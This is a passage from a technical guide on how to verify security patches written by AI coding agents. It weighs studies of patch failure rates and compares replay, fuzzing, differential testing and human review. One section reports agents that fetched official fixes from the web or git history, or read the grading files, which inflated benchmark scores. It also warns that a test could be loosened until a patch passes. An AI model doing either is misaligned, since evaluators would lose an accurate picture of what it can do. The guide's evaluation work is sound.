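Fuzzers usually detect a problem because the program crashes, but a path traversal attack returns a file without any crash. The verifier therefore has to turn the requirement into an error that the fuzzer can detect. In Python, a test can replace the `open` function that the site's module uses:

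```python
def checked_open(path, *args, **kwargs):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    assert os.path.commonpath(["/srv/files", real]) == "/srv/files", real
    return open(path, *args, **kwargs)

download_site.open = checked_open
```

Any request that makes the site open a file outside the folder now fails the assertion. The fuzzer can build names from pieces such as `..`, `/`, `files`, `-old`, `x` and `report.pdf`. These six make 1,296 four-piece strings, five of which get past the incomplete check, including `../files-old`. A computer can try them all in seconds. The assertion fails even if no folder of that name exists, so the test finds the flaw before anyone creates `files-2026`. Like the Semgrep rule for `safe_path`, the test misses code that reads files without calling `open`.

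### When there is no PoC

A static alert usually comes without an exploit, but an agent can often write one. Iranmanesh and colleagues gave an attacking agent descriptions of 101 known vulnerabilities, with the suspected path from source to sink where available. The agent had three attempts at each and produced a working proof-of-concept exploit for 99. That rate won't carry over to ordinary alerts, because all 101 vulnerabilities were real, the researchers had checked the Java findings by hand, and every project had a container for building and running it.

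Iranmanesh and colleagues accept a PoC only if it enters through a real entry point of the product and observes the harmful effect. A script that calls an internal function and prints "vulnerable" meets neither condition. The verifier should apply the same standard, because an agent asked for a PoC can easily produce something that only looks like one.

If nobody can build a PoC within a reasonable budget, this may only be because the code depends on hardware or a partner's system that the verifier doesn't have. The verifier can still run weaker tests, such as calling the repaired function directly with hostile values. This tests the function's check but not whether an attacker can reach the function. For an SQL injection alert, the verifier can log what the program sends to the database and confirm that the visitor's text arrives as data, not as part of the command. For a public storage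 folder, the verifier can apply the repaired settings to a test account and request a file without logging in.

When P2PATCH cannot produce a PoC, it reports failure and doesn't attempt a repair. That is sensible for an automatic system but too strict as a general policy, because it would leave an obvious SQL injection unrepaired whenever the test database is unavailable. A better policy would depend on the kind of patch. A patch that removes the dangerous operation, for example by switching to a parameterized query, is fairly easy to judge by reading it. If the patch instead keeps the operation and adds a filter, its safety depends on exactly what the filter lets through, which is hard to judge without attacking it. The verifier should hold a filter patch until someone can test it, and should record for either kind of patch that nobody replayed an attack.

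### 1Password's test of 6,080 patches

In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (published 6 August 2026, revised 26 October), the password-manager company 1Password tested how often current models write complete fixes for complicated flaws. The researchers chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities whose fixes the models were unlikely to have seen in training. These were in the Linux kernel, the messaging server ActiveMQ, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the Spring AI framework, and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. Each complete fix required changes to several files, functions or code paths.

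In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each write 540 patches per vulnerability, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three working environments. The environments allowed a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, or free exploration. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. The researchers removed 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked up the official patch, leaving 6,080.

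| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and left other behaviour intact | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Patches in the middle group rejected valid inputs, for example, or replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones. Most patches in the last group missed an exploit path. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 49.3% of all patches left at least one exploit path open, and that models often focused on the attack in the PoC and overlooked similar code elsewhere.

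More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were also fragile: they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. The Spring AI flaw let an attacker's text reach a component that evaluates expressions as code. Both models often patched it by escaping certain characters in the text, which can block the PoC but fail against another input. The correct fix replaces the component with a restricted one, so it no longer matters which characters get through. 1Password reports on the page for its research unit, *Off-by-1 Labs*, that 17% of patches fixed the flaw robustly.

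Even with carefully checked information about the vulnerability and its fix, only 31% of patches were clean, according to 1Password. It reports 15% with wrong information, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Underhill, reporting on the original paper, gives success rates of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. If only 31% of patches were clean with correct guidance, Underhill's rates probably also count fixes that changed other behaviour. 1Password's 15% appears to be Underhill's 15.2%, rounded. If so, it should be compared with the 65%, and the rate of clean fixes with wrong guidance was below 15%.

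The models did much worse with wrong guidance than with none. Underhill reports that they often followed it even when the results of running the code contradicted it. A verifier who isn't sure of the cause should therefore give the agent the requirement and the PoC, but no guess about the repair.

The 26.0% figure has several weaknesses. The researchers tested only six vulnerabilities, which they selected for their complicated fixes. They also chose how many of the prompts contained errors, which affects the average. 1Password used the study to launch its research unit, so it had an interest in a striking result. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* points out that the study did not include the strongest models of the time, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (CyberScoop's own 47% success figure seems to include the fixes that changed behaviour.)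 1Password now says that its cost limits and default tool settings may have held the models back.

The grading is a more serious problem. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that cites sections of the paper, objects that the two models under test also graded the patches. Their grades matched the researchers' own review 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the reference fix given to the graders contained its own bug, which the kernel's maintainers corrected one commit later. By flyingpenguin's account, 248 of 783 patches for that flaw reproduced the bug, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. Hussain (2026) says in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that Trail of Bits, a security company where she once worked, also called the benchmark misleading.

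The study undercounts new vulnerabilities because of the missed kernel bugs, and flyingpenguin also describes flawed Chrome patches that the graders passed as clean. But the graders disagree with people a third of the time, so they may also have failed some good patches, and the true rate of clean fixes could be higher or lower than 26%. The finding that models repair the route used in the PoC and miss a parallel one is more reliable, because anyone can confirm it by reading the published patches.

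### What people found in patches that passed

Other researchers had people examine patches that had already passed a replay. This is closer to the verifier's situation, since a verifier only has to decide on patches that pass.

*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (Team Atlanta, Georgia Tech, 2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model, in their latest versions as of February. It used 63 crashes from the final of a US government competition in automated security, all caused by vulnerabilities that experts had planted in 24 C and Java projects. For each crash, the agent received the code, a crashing input and the crash log, and had up to three attempts at a patch. The patch had to compile, pass the project's existing tests and survive a replay of the crashing input. If it failed, the agent saw the error output.

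The team then reviewed all 630 results by hand. Depending on the combination, about 20% to 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The best combination correctly patched about 45 of the 63 crashes and the weakest about 36. Agents have improved since 2025, when an older version of Claude Code correctly patched 33 and about 38% of its passing patches were wrong. The team ran each combination once, so small differences between agents mean little.

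Across all ten, the reviewers found 145 wrong patches and sorted them by type. Some patches had more than one problem.

| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke other behaviour | 55 |
| Suppressed the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak | 28 |
| Trusted a function or type that it shouldn't have | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

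In one symptom patch, the agent reset an invalid pointer where the program crashed. It did not change the shared function that should have set the pointer, so other code that calls the function could fail in the same way. Testing exploit variants and sibling code paths has a good chance of exposing symptom patches and patches with weak checks. It is much less useful for catching the largest group, patches that stop the attack but break something else.

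To test how well automatic checks can distinguish between patches, Wang and colleagues compared their repair agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++. The two performed about equally well on replays of the PoC and of fuzzer-generated variants, and on the projects' tests. Both produced a passing patch for 144 of the bugs. Experts compared these patches without knowing which tool had written which. They saw no difference in 37 cases, preferred Kumushi's patch in 68, and preferred Codex's in 39. A gap this large between the two tools would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.0065).

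Wang and colleagues argue that replay-based checks are complete but not sound, meaning that a correct patch will pass, but a patch that passes may leave the flaw reachable by a route that no test input takes. Adding more inputs reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Their experiment supports this, since experts could see a difference between the tools' patches that 12 hours of fuzzing per bug did not reveal. It doesn't show how many of the patches were unsafe, because an expert may prefer one of two correct patches for being cleaner. The researchers also built one of the two tools, which could have biased the results, although the blind comparison reduces that concern.

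The manual audit by Zheng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On 101 real memory errors, CodeMechanic's first attempts produced 47.6% more patches that passed a replay than those of the better of two rival agents. When the researchers compared passing patches with the developers' own repairs, CodeMechanic had 3.4 to 4.3 times as many that behaved identically as its rivals did. If the better rival had 100 passing patches, CodeMechanic had about 148. Even if all 148 matched the developers' repairs, at most 148 / 3.4, or about 43, of the rival's patches could have matched them. At least 57% of the rival's passing patches therefore behaved differently from the developers' repairs, provided that the audit covered all the passing patches. Some of those may still have been acceptable, because a vulnerability can have more than one correct fix.

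### Attacking each new patch

P2PATCH searches for variants as part of the repair. One agent writes a PoC from the original finding, and a second agent patches the code until that PoC fails. The first agent then attacks the patched program. If it finds another way to exploit the same vulnerability, the second agent must revise the patch to block the new attack as well as the earlier ones. This continues for up to four rounds. A separate program runs each attack and records whether it worked, so neither agent makes that judgment.

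In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the first PoC. The rate did not fall in later rounds. Another attack got past 37% of the patches that had been strengthened once. In the next two rounds the rates were 53% and 50%, though those rounds included only 15 and 8 patches. These runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, for both roles. With three other models, the rate was between 31% and 47%. Iranmanesh and colleagues did not automatically check that each new attack differed from the earlier ones, so they treat 41% as an upper limit on distinct bypasses.

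The researchers tested the finished patches with a separate set of handwritten attacks that the agents never saw. Of these, 324 worked on the vulnerable code but failed on the official fix. Patches from a single-pass repair without a PoC blocked an average of 78.1% of these attacks per vulnerability, compared with 84.7% for patches from the full process. For another 66 attacks that worked even on the official fix, the average rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The full process raised the cost per vulnerability from $0.45 to $2.09.

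The second set of attacks also matters to anyone who judges a fix against the maintainers' patch, because that patch may leave other ways in. The researchers found such gaps in the official fixes for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities. Projects later closed 14 of the gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

If the agent saw the PoC while writing the patch, replaying it can still show that the patch is wrong, because a patch that fails to block a known attack is unacceptable. But it is poor evidence that the patch is right. An agent that is allowed to revise its patch until the PoC fails will almost always submit one that passes, whether the patch is good or bad, so passing hardly distinguishes between them. The 41 bypassed patches had all passed. The 98 patches that P2PATCH accepted had all blocked every attack the agents found, but only 76 blocked every hidden attack that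 the official fix blocks. An older tool, LoopRepair, did worse. It accepted its own patches for 30 of 40 bugs after replaying a single crashing input, and on the 39 bugs that the researchers could score, only 10 patches blocked all such hidden attacks.

Seeing a PoC can lead an agent to write a narrower patch. For one archive-unpacking vulnerability, the patching agent that saw the PoC fixed only the route it used, while the agent that saw no PoC fixed several. The attacking agent found no second route, so the patching agent was never prompted to widen its fix. This was a single case, and on average patches written with a PoC blocked slightly more of the hidden attacks, though the difference could be due to chance.

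There is therefore no reason to withhold the proof-of-concept exploit from the agent, as long as the patch must stop hidden attacks to pass. A published exploit makes a poor hidden attack, because the agent may find it online or may have learned it in training. Iranmanesh and colleagues switched off web access for this reason, but acknowledge that they could not remove what the models had learned in training.

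### Why the failure rates differ

The failure rates in these studies have different denominators, which explains much of the spread.

| Study | Patches counted | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | All attempts except 400 | Mainly the two models under test | 53.9% failed or added a vulnerability |
| Luo and colleagues | All attempts, best configuration | Hidden exploits and ordinary tests | 71.7% failed |
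| Team Atlanta | Those that passed a build, tests and a replay | People | About 20–40% wrong |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Those that blocked the first PoC | New attacks by an agent | Up to 41% bypassed |

1Password counted patches that a simple replay would have rejected, so its rate is bound to be higher than Team Atlanta's. Luo and colleagues set a harder task than either. Their agents had to repair every vulnerability without knowing how many there were or where, whereas an agent that starts from a scanner alert already has a location. Most of the 71.7% may therefore reflect flaws that the agents never found.

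The vulnerabilities differ too. 1Password picked flaws that spread across several parts of a program, while Team Atlanta aimed for a broad range and did not select for difficulty. Iranmanesh and colleagues' 41% also leaves out patches that broke something else, because an attacking agent can find only remaining ways in. Breaking something else was the most common fault Team Atlanta's reviewers found.

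Team Atlanta's range is the closest guide to how likely a patch is to be wrong after it has passed a replay and the project's tests. However, its agents started from crashes, while most static alerts concern flaws that don't cause one, and stronger models have appeared since February. The range also describes patches that had not yet been attacked with variants. A patch that has survived hidden variants, attacks on its sibling paths and some fuzzing should be less likely to be wrong, but none of these studies measured by how much.

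## Testing that the software still does its job

The security requirement covers only what the server must refuse, so a patch that disables downloads altogether would meet it. The verifier therefore needs a second requirement for what the server must keep doing:

> Customers can still download every file in `/srv/files` that they could download before the patch.

Both Team Atlanta and 1Password found many patches that stopped the attack but changed other behaviour.

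### The project's existing tests

The verifier runs the project's tests first on the original code, to see which already fail, and then on the patched code. Both runs should use the original test files, in case the agent edited them. If a test passed before and fails now, the patch has probably broken something, although occasionally the test relied on the unsafe behaviour.

A pass means much less. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), the study behind the Help Net Security figures mentioned earlier, Le, Shi and Xing of Northwestern University gave agents 112 real bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. The agents received a description of each bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but no PoC. The researchers replayed the PoC ten times on each patched program, then ran the existing tests, and finally ran the tests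 that the maintainers had added with their own fix.

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' tests passed | Crash stopped but maintainers' tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The first three percentages in each row are shares of all 112 bugs, and the last is a share of the patches that stopped the crash. Scores on the existing tests differed little between models, and the weakest model scored highest. An agent that changed nothing would probably have scored close to 100%, because the vulnerable program normally passes its own tests. A test that requests `../files-old/x` would exist only if somebody had thought of that attack, and that person would probably have fixed the flaw too.

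Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked directly for patches that pass the tests and are still vulnerable. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks and obtained 1,030 usable results. Of the tasks, 65 were repairs of real vulnerabilities, and the other 85 asked for a secure version of a short piece of insecure code. The researchers checked each result at four levels:

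1. The code has no syntax errors.
2. Its imports and structure are sound, and it passes the available tests.
3. The Python scanner Bandit reports no high-severity finding.
4. A risk score stays below a threshold. The score rises if, for example, the code contains both untrusted input and a dangerous operation.

At least one of the last two levels flagged 252 patches that had passed the first two. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 170 as vulnerable, including 39 with a relevant but incomplete defence. The 170 vulnerable patches make up 17% of all the results, so the share among patches that passed the tests must be at least as high. In 82 of them, the agent left out a necessary protection, often renaming variables or adding a length check but keeping the dangerous call. In 52 it introduced a new vulnerability, and in the remaining 36 the defence was too weak. One patch for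 path traversal compared paths as plain text, the same kind of mistake as the incomplete `startswith` check.

The 17% could be too low, because nobody reviewed patches that neither Bandit nor the risk score had flagged. The score is also based on pattern matching rather than on running an attack. But every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current agents may do considerably better.

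### Tests that maintainers add with a fix

When maintainers repair a vulnerability, they often add a test that shows how the repaired program should behave. Le and colleagues give the example of PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between its two arguments. If one argument is a number and the other is a string containing a number, PHP should convert the string and list numbers.

To tell whether both arguments were strings, the code added up two internal numbers that stood for their types. Two strings give 6 + 6 = 12, but 5 + 7 is also 12, so the function could treat a floating-point number as text and crash. There are two plausible patches:

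- The maintainers replaced the sum with a separate check of each argument. Mixed pairs now go to the code that lists numbers.
- An automated repair tool kept the sum and added a check just before the crash, which raises an error unless both arguments are strings.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. The maintainers' new test calls `range(9.9, '0')`, which should return ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. It does with the maintainers' patch, but it raises an error with the tool's patch. The tool's patch would therefore break a working PHP program that makes this call.

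Sources disagree about which call originally crashed. Le and colleagues give `range(9.9, [])`, but *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the maintainers' test, whose title contains `range(9.9, '0')`. If the title is right, the PoC was a legitimate call, and a replay that only checks for a crash would approve a patch that wrongly rejects it. The verifier should therefore work out what the program ought to do with the PoC, which may be to return a normal result.

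Yu and colleagues tested three older repair systems on 209 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Of 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the maintainers' tests. The researchers attributed 54% of these failures to patches that broke the software's specification or documented behaviour, and 41% to patches made in the wrong place. Opus 4.7's failure rate of 32.7% is lower, but it comes from 33 failures among 101 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 42%.

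A verifier can rarely use such tests directly, because an alert in a company's own code has no official fix and therefore no maintainers' tests. The tests are available when someone is patching an old version or a private copy of open-source software that its maintainers have already fixed. Otherwise, they are mainly useful for measuring how good an agent is.

### When a maintainers' test rejects a good patch

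A patch can also fail a maintainers' test merely because it makes a different design choice. Some of the tests that Yu and colleagues collected specify exactly how the program must refuse bad input. One for the image tool Exiv2 requires exit code 253 and particular messages, and one for Python requires a `TypeError`. A patch that refused the same input with another code or error would fail, even if it was just as safe. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tests may be too narrow.

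Neither study measures how often this happens. Yu and colleagues sorted all 1,250 failures into types of mistake but had no category for a sound patch that the test wrongly rejected. They also classed a patch as missing the root cause if it edited a different function from the maintainers' fix, although a change to a different function can sometimes repair the flaw properly.

The tests also accept some bad patches. Yu and colleagues compared the 1,702 passing patches with the official fixes and found that 74% were equivalent, but 10% got round a safety check, for instance by deleting it. If we add those 172 patches to the 1,250 that failed, the researchers rejected 48% of the patches that had passed the basic checks. Le and colleagues treat the pass rate on maintainers' tests as a lower bound on patch quality, while Yu and colleagues call it an upper bound. It is strictly neither, because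 the tests can both reject good patches and accept bad ones.

When a patch fails such a test, the verifier should find out what the test's expected result is based on. If the documentation, a specification or another program that calls the code requires the behaviour, the failure counts against the patch. The PHP patch fails because PHP's specification allows mixed arguments. If the test only checks for the maintainers' choice of message or error code, the verifier can change it to accept any safe refusal and run it again.

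The replay script in the previous section is too strict in this way. It accepts only status 403, so it would return "inconclusive" for a patch that blocks the attack with a 404. Accepting both codes is reasonable unless some other program depends on the 403. The agent shouldn't make this change, and the verifier should write down the reason for it before running the test again. Otherwise it is too easy to keep loosening the test until the patch passes.

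Comparing a patch's text with the official fix is even less reliable. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that adapt a known fix to another version of the software. They found that requiring an exact match underrated patches that needed more adaptation. For 45 cases, they also ran the patched code against a PoC and tests. The agent PortGPT succeeded in 80% of these cases both by this measure and by a looser comparison with the known fix, but the two methods disagreed on two cases. Because the totals are equal, the comparison must have wrongly passed one patch and wrongly failed another. The totals do not show how often a patch blocks the PoC but fails the tests.

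### Leaked answers and false failures

Anyone who tests an agent on past vulnerabilities, or relies on a vendor's success rate, also needs to know how the test was run. Le and colleagues caught agents finding the official fix in three places:

- With web search on, one agent fetched the fix within its first four actions.
- Another searched the project's git history, its record of past changes, and copied an earlier fix for a related bug almost line by line.
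- A third could read the files used for grading, and its edits were identical to the official patch.

Looking up the official fix is a sensible way to repair a known vulnerability, and it is no reason to reject the patch. But it makes an agent's success rate in tests higher than it would be on new vulnerabilities, which have no official fix to find. Switching off web search does not prevent this, because an agent with a command line can download the fix in other ways. Le and colleagues recommend blocking the network, replacing the git history with a single commit and keeping the grading files where the agent cannot read them.

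An agent may also remember the fix from its training. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared agents' patches with the official ones on SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 repair tasks. On average, 25% of the agents' patches were nearly the same as the official ones, compared with 11% when the models worked without an agent's tools. Shen and colleagues attribute the similarity to memory and suggest that agents recall more because they see more of the code. But according to Le and colleagues, SEC-bench leaves the full git history in place, so some agents may have looked up the fix instead.

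Other errors make agents look worse than they are. In the web framework Fiber, an agent wrote a correct fix and updated a test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same test, so the benchmark could not add their version to the file and recorded a failure. In one full run, collisions like this affected about 32% of cases. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests. They also found that Claude Code was calling a second model before each command. Their system had no connection to that model, so every command stalled for about two minutes, which made the agent look slow or incapable. A timeout or a test that cannot be installed should count as inconclusive, as in a replay.

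Giving the agent more information also helped, but mostly with passing the crash check. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects, it stopped 23 of 25 crashes instead of 18, but the number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 7 to 9. For the Go projects, adding a PoC in readable source code raised the number of crashes stopped from 43 to 59 out of 62, but the number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests only from 26 to 30. The researchers ran each configuration once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

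### New tests for allowed inputs

If there are no tests from the maintainers, the verifier can write some from the second requirement. The most useful test inputs are legitimate ones that resemble an attack, because an overly strict patch is most likely to reject those.

| File name that must still work | Faulty patch that would refuse it |
|---|---|
| `2026/report.pdf` | Rejects every `/` |
| `archive.tar.gz` | Allows only one dot |
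| `q3..final.pdf` | Rejects any name containing `..` |
| `latest.pdf`, a link to `2026/report.pdf` | Rejects all links |

A short test can request each name and compare the response with the expected file:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("name", EXPECTED)
def test_allowed_download(client, name):
    response = client.get("/download", query_string={"name": name})
    assert response.status_code == 200
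    assert response.data == EXPECTED[name]
```

Here `EXPECTED` maps each name to the contents of its file. The last line is necessary because the patched code could return an empty or wrong file with a normal status code. The preview function needs similar tests, with the names sent through its queue.

On the original code, these tests must pass and the attacks must succeed. If `latest.pdf` fails on both versions, the test setup is probably missing the link, and the result can't be used to judge the patch. A test that passes before the patch and fails afterwards shows that the patch is too strict. If all the tests pass on the patched code, the verifier knows only that these names work.

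Some inputs don't clearly fit either description. The name `2026/../report.pdf` leads to a permitted file, but the requirement is only that customers can still get that file, which they can do by asking for `report.pdf`. A patch may therefore reject the longer form unless customers use it.

The agent's own tests are worth running too, but they cannot replace the verifier's. If the agent wrongly believes that no legitimate file name contains two dots in a row, it may write a test that requires the server to refuse `q3..final.pdf`.

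### Comparing old and new behaviour

Written tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Running two versions of the program on many harmless inputs and comparing the results can reveal unexpected changes.

Shen and colleagues used this method to test 11 agents on their own benchmark of 213 C and C++ vulnerabilities. They generated inputs with fuzzers and kept those that caused no memory error in either the vulnerable program or a version with a carefully checked fix. On these inputs, the agent's version had to produce the same output as the fixed one. It also had to pass the project's tests and withstand variants of the attack. On average, agents stopped the PoC in 83.1% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 45.3%. The researchers deliberately made the tasks difficult by choosing flaws whose real fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report.

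Without the output comparison, the average success rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. For OpenAI's Codex, 18 patches failed only this check. The researchers read all 18 and judged that none fixed the vulnerability, so the comparison raised no false alarms here. Another agent, Claude Code, stopped a memory error in assimp, a library that loads 3D models, by rewriting a loop. The patched library no longer crashed, but it returned models with a different number of faces.

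The comparison should be based on what the program returns to its users. Two correct programs can reach the same answer by different steps, so Shen and colleagues warn that a test that compares values inside the program may reject good patches.

A verifier usually has no fixed version to compare with and must use the vulnerable original instead. For a website, recorded traffic can supply the inputs:

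1. Take a sample of real requests and remove passwords and personal data.
2. Run the old and new code side by side, each with its own copy of the same files and database. Disconnect anything that sends emails or takes payments.
3. Send every request to both versions and compare the status codes and contents.
4. Repeat the requests on the old version and ignore details that vary by themselves, such as the time of day.
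5. Decide for each remaining difference whether the security requirement calls for it.

Suppose the verifier replays 10,000 requests to the download site and 60 responses differ. Twelve of these requests use `../` to try to reach files outside the folder, so the new version is right to refuse them. The other 48 are for files such as `archive/2019.pdf`. When the main disk filled up, the owner replaced the `archive` folder with a link to `/mnt/archive` on another disk. The corrected patch follows links and refuses these files because their real location is outside `/srv/files`. The existing tests missed this because the test machine has no such link.

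The patch meets the security requirement exactly, so the requirement itself needs review. The owner might move the files back or add `/mnt/archive` as a second permitted folder. The verifier should not just report 48 failures to the agent, because the agent could restore the downloads by no longer following links, which would reopen one of the attacks.

Recorded traffic includes only the requests made during the recording. For example, a recording from one week in March may contain no requests for the annual tax report. Fuzzing or handwritten tests can fill some of these gaps.

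The vulnerable version can also give wrong answers on harmless inputs. Shen and colleagues describe a compiler bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, that made some methods read the wrong arguments. An agent added a check at the point of the crash and left the compiler unchanged. Some inputs still produced a wrong answer without crashing, as they had before the patch. Comparing the old and new versions would show no difference on those inputs, so the verifier needs a test that checks for the right answer.

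## Review by people and by a second model

A reviewer who reads the patch can notice a case that no test or attack covered. In a suitability review, a person judges whether a patch removes the vulnerability and whether it is fit to merge. A patch can meet one of these criteria and fail the other.

### Five questions for the reviewer

The order of the questions below matters because a wrong answer to an early one usually makes the later answers unreliable. The answers are for the agent's first patch to the download site, which has the incomplete `startswith` check.

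1. What is the root cause? The server lets a visitor's text choose a file and never confirms that the file is inside `/srv/files`. "The name contains `..`" describes only one attack, and a reviewer who took it for the cause might approve a filter that strips out `../`.
2. Does the patch act on that cause? Only partly. The agent put its check in the right place, between building the path and opening the file, but the check compares characters when it should compare folders.
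3. Which other paths lead to the same flaw? The preview function builds a path in the same way from a name in the message queue, and the patch does not touch it.
4. What behaviour changes? The server now answers some requests with a 403. The check doesn't follow links, so customers can still download `archive/2019.pdf` from the second disk.
5. What evidence came with the patch? If the pull request reports only that CodeQL raised no alert, the reviewer has learned nothing about sibling folders or the preview function. A replay log from both versions would be much better evidence.

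The reviewer should answer the first question before reading the agent's explanation, because a convincing but wrong account of the cause can make the patch look right.

A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a correct patch. In *Security in a Workflow*, Basu and Staron (2026) gave 25 known vulnerabilities in C programs to a chain of agents, in which one diagnosed the flaw, another wrote a patch and a third verified it. One of these, CVE-2026-3547, was an out-of-bounds read. The program could read memory beyond the end of the data it had received because a loop compared its position with the wrong length.

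The diagnosing agent correctly identified the type of flaw, the line, the cause and the impact. The patching agent then wrote code with length checks inside the loop but kept the faulty comparison in the loop's condition. Basu and Staron, who judged patches by reading them against the developers' fixes, concluded that the vulnerability was still there. A reviewer who read the correct diagnosis and then saw the length checks could easily have approved the patch. To answer the second question, the reviewer has to look at the comparison itself, which had not changed.

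### How reliable human reviewers are

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches. Agents had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions.

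To measure that noise, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of them.

This baseline changes how we should read any gap between automatic checks and reviewers. Suppose the maintainers approve 34 of 100 agent patches that passed the tests. The same maintainers would be expected to approve only 68 of 100 patches that are good enough to merge, so 34 approvals are what we would expect if 50 of the agent's patches were good, not just 34.

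More generally, let *g* be the share of patches that are good, *a* the chance that a reviewer approves a good patch, and *b* the chance that the reviewer approves a bad one. The share approved is then *p* = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*, which gives

*g* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

METR's adjustment divides *p* by *a*, which assumes that *b* is zero. If the maintainers also approved 10% of bad patches, the share of good patches in the example would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 54% to 80%, and that uncertainty alone would put the example's 50% anywhere from about 43% to 63%.

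A team that samples its own agent's patches can use the same method by mixing in some unlabelled, trusted human fixes. Suppose the reviewer rejects 6 of 50 agent patches and 3 of 25 human ones. Both rates are 12%, so the sample is no evidence that the agent's patches are worse. This comparison applies only to rejections that rest on judgement. If the reviewer rejects a patch because `../files-old/x` still returns a file, the patch is insecure however strict that reviewer usually is.

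The low approval rate for human patches seems to come largely from disagreement about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated those patches, on average, 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore repeated the comparison, counting a patch as a success if the maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way there. The results were very similar, so disagreement about finishing touches doesn't explain the gap between test results and reviewers' decisions.

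The study is a limited guide to security fixes. The benchmark's tasks were not chosen for security, the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and the agents could not revise their patches after feedback as a human contributor would. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automated tests. METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable patches.

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 cases from Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other projects in which developers merged a change containing a vulnerability that somebody later reported. Seven of those changes were attempts at a security repair or hardening that left the vulnerability reachable. The cases show that a change can be insecure even after experienced developers approve it, but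 they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss a flaw, because the researchers looked only for changes that had been merged.

### Why projects reject agents' fixes

Outside experiments, the usual record of a reviewer's judgement is whether the project merged the pull request. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 3,225 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude in public projects. The projects closed 1,497 of them (46%) without merging. The researchers read the discussions of 306 rejected fixes to find out why they were rejected. The table combines some of their smaller categories.

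| Reason for rejection | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason | 151 | 49.3% |
| Nobody had worked on it for some time | 53 | 17.3% |
| The agent failed or reached a usage limit | 26 | 8.5% |
| The build or the tests failed | 21 | 6.9% |
| The fix was incorrect or incomplete | 19 | 6.2% |
| Another pull request replaced it | 18 | 5.9% |
| The developers solved the issue another way | 8 | 2.6% |
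| Other | 10 | 3.3% |

The reasons for rejection do not include insecurity. Of the 155 rejected fixes with a clear reason, 41 (26%) were rejected because the fix was wrong or incomplete, did not pass the build or tests, or broke something else. The 46% rejection rate therefore does not measure how many fixes were bad. The classification is also fairly rough, since the two people who labelled the fixes disagreed on 93 of the 306.

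Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 675 security-related pull requests from the same public collection. They selected these by searching for words such as "vulnerability" and "injection" and having a language model check the results. Projects had merged 52.4% and closed 32.4%, and the rest were still open. Inactivity and missing tests were again common reasons for rejection.

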